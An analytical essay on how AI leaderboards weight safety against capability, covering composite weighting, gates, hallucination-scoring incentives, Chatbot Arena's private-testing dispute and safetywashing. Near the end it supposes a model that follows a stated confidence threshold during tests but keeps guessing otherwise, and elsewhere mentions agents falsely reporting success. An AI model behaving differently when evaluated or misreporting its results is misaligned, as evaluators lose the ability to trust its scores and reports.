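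share of the safety test = 1 / (1 + k + k(k − 1)r)

If a composite gives equal weight to one safety test and k = 9 capability tests that correlate with each other at r = 0.7, the safety test supplies 1/60.4, or 1.7%, of the variance in composite scores. The capability tests rise and fall together, so their differences add up, while the safety test is uncorrelated with them. The composite correlates at 0.99 with the average of the capability tests alone. The safety test would need about 46% of the total weight to supply half the variance.

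The problem is worse if the safety test correlates negatively with the capability tests. If its correlation with each one is −0.3, its correlation with the composite is −0.23. Safer models then tend to rank lower, even though a higher safety score raises the composite.

In *Ratings and Rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) proposed a different measure of a component's influence, defined as the fraction of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the component and the composite are linearly related, this fraction is their squared correlation. In the example, it is 0.72 for each capability test and 0.017 for the safety test, a more than 40-fold difference even though the tests have equal weights.

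They applied the measure to six composites, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated and actual importance often differed greatly. In many cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of positive weights could have produced the importance the designers declared.

#### Non-hallucination in the Intelligence Index

By the same formula, non-hallucination, which has a 5% weight, would supply only about 0.4% of the variance in the index. This rough estimate assumes that the other nine scores correlate with one another at 0.7, that non-hallucination is unrelated to them, and that all ten have the same standard deviation. A correlation of 0.7 is plausible, since Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in an earlier set of Artificial Analysis scores.

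The result could be very different among the leading models, however. The four hallucination rates reported in the autumn (59%, 50%, 11% and 4%) have a standard deviation of 24 points, while the four best scores on FrontierCode 2.0 range only from 42% to 46%. If top models' capability scores had a standard deviation of 5 points and correlated at 0.3, non-hallucination would account for about 14% of the variance, nearly three times its stated weight.

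The influence of a weight therefore depends on which models are compared. A 5% weight may be negligible in a table of 500 models but important in a comparison of the top five. Designers could show this difference by publishing each score's correlation with the total, once for all models and once for the top models.

### Ways of combining scores

With a weighted average, a model can offset any low score with high enough scores elsewhere. The OECD handbook calls this compensability and describes alternatives that limit it, such as the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The table below uses invented scores. The safety score is the percentage of tasks on which an agent did nothing harmful, and the gate gives an overall score of zero to any agent with a safety score below 60.

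| Agent | Capability | Safety | Average | Geometric mean | Average with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| C | 40 | 99 | 69.5 | 62.9 | 69.5 |

Agent A has the best average even though it does something harmful on half of its tasks, and only the gate rules it out. The geometric mean puts B first because it penalizes uneven scores, though it also penalizes C's weak capability.

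#### Average win rates

Stanford's HELM collection originally ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of other models it beats, and the leaderboard averaged this across tests. Tests with widely spread scores don't get extra weight under this method, because win rates cover the same range on every test. But a one-point lead counts as much as a 50-point lead if no other model scores in between.

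A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose model A scores 90 on capability and 70 on safety, while B scores 80 on both. Each beats the other on one measure, so both have an average win rate of 50%. Then three models are added that score between 80 and 90 on capability and below 70 on safety. A now beats all four rivals on capability and three on safety, so its average win rate rises to 87.5%. B loses to all four on capability and beats all four on safety, so it stays at 50%.

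High scores on some tests can also offset low scores on others when a leaderboard uses win rates. If a suite has nine capability tests and one safety test, a model that wins every capability comparison and loses every safety comparison has an average win rate of 90%.

#### Fitted weights

A leaderboard that uses principal components or a logistic model calculates its weights from the data. Epoch AI says its index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, meaning signal about the ability that the benchmarks share.

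This is reasonable for a capability score but a poor way to include safety, because a safety test gets less weight the more weakly it correlates with the capability tests. In the example with nine correlated capability tests and one unrelated safety test, the first principal component gives the safety test a weight of zero. If the safety test had a correlation of 0.1 with each capability test, it would get about a sixth of the weight of a capability test.

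#### Gates

AutomationBench-AA has a 5% weight in the Intelligence Index. The firm sorts the checks for each task into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. The agent's score on a task is the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke any guardrail.

Capability can't make up for a violation within a task, but it can across tasks, because the benchmark averages the task scores. An agent that does 80% of the tasks perfectly and breaks a guardrail on the other 20% scores 80. An agent that never breaks a guardrail but completes 75% of the objectives on every task scores 75, so the first agent ranks higher.

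The gate also gives a task with a guardrail violation a score of zero, so an agent that finishes its work but sends a confidential file to the wrong person scores the same as an agent that gives up. If an agent breaks a guardrail on 10% of tasks and would otherwise have completed 80% of the objectives in those tasks, it loses 8 points on AutomationBench-AA but only 0.4 points on the full index.

Artificial Analysis also reports how often an agent completes every objective without a violation. GPT-6 Astra did this on 41.6% of the tasks but scored 68.5% with partial credit. A buyer who cares about safety would also need the share of tasks with a violation, because neither score separates harmful work from unfinished work.

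Other tests have gates too. FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to an attempt that fails a blocking check or that a scanner flags for looking up the solution. *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis's list of its tests, describes a legal benchmark called Harvey LAB-AA, in which work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

A gate on the whole composite would be much stricter, but it would make small measurement errors matter more. Suppose a leaderboard excludes any agent that breaks a rule on more than 5 of 100 test tasks. An agent with a true violation rate of exactly 5% would pass about 62% of the time. The designer would also have to decide which violations count, since otherwise a rude email would count as much as a deleted database.

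| Method | Can capability make up for unsafe behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Average win rate | Yes, by winning on more tests |
| Fitted weights | Yes, and a distinct safety score may get almost no weight |
| Geometric mean | Partly, unless the safety score is zero |
| Gate on each task | Not within a task, but yes across tasks |
| Gate on the whole composite | No, if the violation rate is above the limit |

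### Boards that keep safety apart

A leaderboard can also keep safety and capability scores from offsetting each other by publishing them separately. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, averages scores from six tests into a Risk Index and shows it beside separate capability leaderboards. Excellent coding ability doesn't improve a model's Risk Index unless greater capability improves its score on one of the six tests.

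Artificial Analysis took the same approach on December 1, 2026, when it launched a Safety Index that doesn't count towards the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

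A separate safety score still depends on weights. The Safety Index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals because the harms are serious. Suppose the index were an ordinary weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would score 67, the same as one that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones. With a weighted harmonic mean, which is zero if either rate is zero, the model that refused everything would score 0.

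Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and shows each model's over-refusal score in parentheses, which avoids having to choose a weight between the two. A model that refuses everything could still rank first, but readers would see its high over-refusal score.

The comparison between proprietary and open-weight models also depends on what the designer decides to test. For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This matches how a determined attacker would reach each model, but it doesn't show how safe an open-weight model would be in a product with added filters. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst on a new tracker of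 how models behave as agents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies instead of models. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, independent experts gave seven companies letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Much of the evidence concerned policies and disclosures, so a company could not raise its grade just by training a more capable model. But a high grade in one area can still offset a low grade in another. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, although no company got more than a D for existential safety.

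MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also uses grades, the lowest of which is "Poor". MLCommons warns that the test covers only a fixed list of hazards, uses single artificial prompts and has substantial uncertainty. Coarse grades hide small differences that may be noise, but two similar systems can still get different grades.

### What could justify the weights

Safety leaderboards usually use equal weights. The Risk Index uses a plain average, and EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that weights each dimension equally. Equal weighting is a sensible starting point when nobody can defend anything more precise, but it isn't neutral, because it implies that losing ten points on one test is as bad as losing ten on any other. As in the Epoch index, splitting one test into two would also double its weight.

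Weights based on expected harm would have a clearer meaning. Suppose one kind of failure happens once in 1,000 uses and costs $10, while another happens once in a million uses and costs $1 million. The expected costs are one cent and one dollar per use, so an equal proportional reduction in the second failure is worth 100 times as much. Yu and colleagues' estimates of exposure to harmful answers would help set such weights, but they cover only how often harm occurs, not how much it costs. For rare disasters, both the frequency and the cost would be largely guesswork.

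Another option is to choose the weights that best predict incidents after deployment. That would at least be testable, but it needs records of incidents for many models, and it would give no weight to a danger that hasn't caused an incident yet.

Safety test results are worth reporting even after the test is saturated, although saturation is a good reason to drop a capability test from a ranking. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its Decision Index, which ranks models that make narrow decisions such as sorting documents. It dropped WildGuardTest, which tests whether models recognize harmful requests and answers, because nearly all models did well on it. The other three tests in the old version each had a weight of 25%, so WildGuardTest must have had 25% too. The ranking probably lost little information, but a buyer would still want to know if a future model failed the test. Artificial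 Analysis could keep such a test as a minimum standard with no weight in the average. The same applies to HarmBench, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists as saturated, based on results for 81 models from HELM's separate safety leaderboard.

However they justify their weights, designers can check how much their conclusions depend on them. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating a composite with other plausible weights and methods and reporting how far the ranks move. In version 5 of the index, six different models led at least one of the nine tests, so the order at the top probably depends on the weights. For instance, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only about one point overall. It led by 4 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0 but trailed by 11 on CritPt, so moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode 2.0 to CritPt would shift the comparison by 1.5 index points and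 put Astra ahead.

A leaderboard's ranking can stay stable while the distances between its scores change, which matters if people use those distances. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training hardly affected the ranking, which correlated at 0.998 with the original. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline decline of 0.73. A buyer who divides a leaderboard's index points by price could run into the same problem.

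## What leaderboards encourage developers to do

A developer that wants a higher place on a composite leaderboard has a limited supply of researchers, computing power and time. The best use of the next month of work is whichever task has the highest value of

weight × expected gain in the score / cost

A safety property that is expensive to improve and has a small weight comes near the bottom of that list. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. They considered an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. They showed that strong rewards for the measured duties draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid by test results may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

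### Dividing effort between two tasks

Suppose a composite score gives capability 90% of the weight and safety 10%. A month of work can raise the capability score by 1 point or the safety score by 4. Working on capability would raise the composite by 0.9 points and working on safety would raise it by 0.4, so the developer gains more from capability even though the safety score is four times as easy to raise. Safety work would raise the composite more only if safety's weight were above 20%.

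In practice the first month on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. If n months raise capability by √n points and safety by 4√n, the best division of the work is

months on safety / months on capability = (4 × safety weight / capability weight)²

| Weight on safety | Months on safety, out of 100 | Gain in safety | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 8 points | 9.8 points |
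| 10% | 16 | 16 points | 9.1 points |
| 20% | 50 | 28 points | 7.1 points |
| 30% | 75 | 35 points | 5.0 points |

Doubling the weight from 10% to 20% triples the time spent on safety. The exact figures depend on the invented returns, but a small weight can affect effort much less than its size suggests.

A safety test that tracks capability makes this worse. In the simple version, if each point of capability also raises the safety score by half a point because the test partly measures knowledge, a month spent on capability adds 0.95 composite points instead of 0.9. The developer's safety score rises without any safety work, and the weight meant for safety increases the reward for capability work.

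The model predicts only whether a leaderboard encourages developers to spend more or less on safety. It can't predict how much any company will spend, because developers also care about customers, laws, lawsuits and their own staff's opinions.

### When a guess raises the index

The push is easiest to calculate for guessing. AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, contributes

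index points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

where the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Take a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, so it earns 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 points.

If the model guesses on one of the 25 questions and is right, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate rises, because there are now 25 wrong answers among 49 questions instead of 50. That subtracts 0.05 points, for a net gain of 0.05. A wrong guess lowers the score by 0.10. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

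For any model with 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of h, a guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds 1/(2 − h). With accuracy a, the threshold on a long test becomes

1 / (3 − 2a − h)

| Accuracy | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| 70% | 63% | 71% | 91% | Never pays |

The last cell shows that giving one more correct answer can lower a model's score. A model with 70 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 6 refusals earns 8.00 points. If it replaces one refusal with a correct answer, it earns 7.96, because its wrong answers now make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This can happen only when accuracy is above 50%.

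Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also describes a net score for the same test, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives none for refusals. If right and wrong answers count equally, the threshold is 50% for every model and the oddity disappears. The index uses the two separate components instead.

When only accuracy counts, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score, but blind guessing is a bad strategy on AA-Omniscience. The model would score 10 points if it refused all 50 questions it couldn't answer, compared with 5.5 if it guessed on all of them with a 10% chance of being right each time.

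### Why models still guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a two-part argument. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

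Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. They call the proof trivial, but it applies to many tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that a refusal may score below a passable answer containing false statements.

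They therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will solve the problem. A single test can stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores elsewhere, but admitting ignorance lowers its scores on most other tests. The Intelligence Index still has some of this problem. Half of its weight comes from tests that mark each attempt only as a pass or a fail, not counting the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. On the command-line tests, an agent that admits it couldn't finish a task gets the same zero as one that falsely reports success.

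The proof shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers' pursuit of scores. Kalai and colleagues don't test that by changing how a benchmark is marked and retraining a model. Developers who faced the same benchmarks in autumn 2026 produced models with hallucination rates from 4% to 59%, so the marking can't be the whole explanation.

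There is some sign that hallucination rates are falling. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives earlier rates of 89% for GPT-5.4, 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the autumn, the same companies had GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. These declines came while Artificial Analysis's index gave non-hallucination a small weight. But Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the questions between the two sets of results, and customers' complaints about false answers could also have lowered the rates.

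### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers adapting to a ranking is Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model, then published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate board for images. Google tested 10 on the main board. They found no unreleased versions from academic laboratories.

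Picking the best of several results raises the reported score even if the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. If the scores vary around the same true value, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 50 about 2.25.

To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

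Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They did, and a 17-point gap is ordinary noise for scores with margins of about plus or minus 20 points. But a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, so Arena hasn't answered the objection.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and these figures can't both be right. Arena objects that the result comes from an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

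New votes remove the effect of luck, but developers can also select or train for answers that voters really do prefer, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It is a benefit only if the version voters prefer is also better for the people who will use it.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard was different from the one it released publicly. The leaderboard's operators, quoted in Willison (2025), said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they added the public version separately. This is direct evidence that a company built a version of a model for the qualities a leaderboard measured.

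Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of data from the Arena. Raising the share of that data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and is judged by an AI, so the figure doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment shows that developers could improve their scores this way, but it doesn't show whether any did.

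Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and others, according to its *FAQ*. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer could test models privately and that it evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

#### The new rules

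Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (policy dated April 30, 2026) adopts some of the critics' suggestions. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it isn't. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting.

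Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and strictly limiting simultaneous private tests, such as to three per developer. The 2026 rules still allow several private versions and let a developer withdraw one during testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules with tighter conditions on public access, does the same. The rules deal fairly well with luck, but developers can still choose the model version that suits Arena's voters best.

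### Which safety results developers publish

A developer can also make its record look better by choosing which results to report. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had published for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had published 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the latter.

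Stanford HAI notes that companies run their own safety tests but rarely publish benchmark results that outsiders can compare, so an empty cell doesn't mean that nobody tested the model. Some gaps may be justified, since several of these benchmarks are old and a company may have better private ones, but a buyer can't use a private test to compare two companies.

The pattern fits the effort model. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena shape how people see new models, and according to Stanford HAI, most of their evaluations concern reasoning, coding, mathematics or images. A developer gains little standing from a good score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, but can be embarrassed by a bad one. Fairness also gets less attention partly because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital.

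When developers do publish safety results, the easiest ones to improve are those that rise with capability. Google DeepMind, for example, reported its score on BBQ Disambiguated as a safety result. A model can answer these bias questions just by reading carefully, so a company that reports this score can expect it to improve with almost every stronger model, even if the model guesses from stereotypes as often as before.

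Ren and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's use of these questions as a mistake, and nothing about the case shows that the company intended to mislead. Winogender, another bias test, could mislead readers in the same way. Its scores correlate with capability at 0.76, and its designers warned that it can't prove an absence of bias.

### Three proposed motives for safetywashing

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why people present capability gains as safety progress.

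First, readers may treat work as safety research by association, because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even when the same paper from another group would look like ordinary capability research. Ren and colleagues observe that "scalable oversight" has become a label for methods that improve mathematics performance. This is some evidence of relabelling, but not evidence that the researchers' names caused it. A fair test would be to give reviewers the same paper under different names and ask them to classify it.

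The second motive is public relations. A company under public or regulatory pressure has an obvious reason to publish flattering safety numbers, and the BBQ case shows that at least one company has published such numbers. This motive has the most support of the three, but the evidence still concerns what companies reported, not why.

The third is funding. Researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but Ren and colleagues offer no data on applications or awards. Someone could check by comparing the goals stated in funded proposals with the capability correlations of the benchmarks the projects improved.

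Safetywashing may also be unintentional. A developer that works only on capability will see its TruthfulQA score rise and may sincerely report that its models have become more truthful.

### A company that gave up points

The Chinese developer Moonshot lowered its own model's score on a hacking test, which the simple effort model wouldn't predict. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, which cut the score from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as mostly a list of benchmark gains, with one unusually frank section on how Moonshot had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

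The removal cancelled about a sixth of the new model's improvement. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one gained 48 points instead of 57.5. The model that Moonshot released is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. On a scale where less hacking skill counts as safer, it would look much worse than the old model, and readers could not tell from its score that Moonshot had chosen to give up some of that skill.

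The missing skills probably had little effect on Moonshot's general leaderboard scores too. The Intelligence Index has no separate hacking test, but Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index, covers security among other subjects. If a tenth of Terminal-Bench's tasks needed the missing skills and the model lost 9.5 percentage points on those tasks, its index score would fall by about 0.1 points.

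Still, Moonshot gained nothing on those leaderboards by removing the material, so it must have had other reasons. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) links the announcement to growing concern that autonomous AI will make hacking worse. A company that releases its weights can't recall them once people have downloaded them, so it has more reason to act before release than a company that only sells access.

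### How far the remedies would help

Ren and colleagues recommend publishing each evaluation's correlation with general capability. This takes little work and would warn readers about cases like BBQ Disambiguated, but it would change what developers do only if readers discount the scores accordingly. It could also reward designers of noisy tests, because noise lowers the correlation, unless they have to publish their tests' reliability too.

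When safety and capability have separate leaderboards, how much safety counts depends on how many customers, journalists and regulators look at the safety board. Its weight could be far more than 5% or close to nothing. Developers can also tune a model to the kind of prompt a board uses. Stanford HAI reports that on AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades under ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

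A separate leaderboard needs a sound measure as much as a composite one does. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an October 2026 revision to the company's score for how reliably agents run commands. The old rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some errors hidden inside chained commands, so an agent could have looked more reliable just by writing its commands differently.

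Gates concentrate developers' effort near the limit. Suppose a composite score drops to zero if an agent breaks a rule on more than 5 of 100 tasks. An agent with six violations and an ungated score of 70 gains 70 points by avoiding one violation. After that, the developer gains nothing by avoiding another. Private retries weaken the gate further. An agent whose true violation rate is exactly 5% passes about 62% of the time, but if its developer can run the test three times and keep the best result, it passes about 94% of the time. The operator should count only the first official attempt or publish all attempts.

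Hidden tests stop developers from training on the exact questions. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had made public. Developers can still train on similar questions and choose among private versions of a model by their scores. Arena's prompts are new every day, but the company shares conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key.

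Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests that already dominate rankings. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

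p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Unlike the threshold in the Intelligence Index, this one doesn't depend on the model's other answers, and the model knows it in advance. Testing at several levels would also show whether a model really becomes more cautious as the penalty grows.

This remedy directly reduces the reward for guessing, but it wouldn't change much unless many benchmark owners adopted it. A model could also learto follow a stated threshold but keep guessing when a user doesn't state one. Testers could check for that by leaving the threshold out of some questions.
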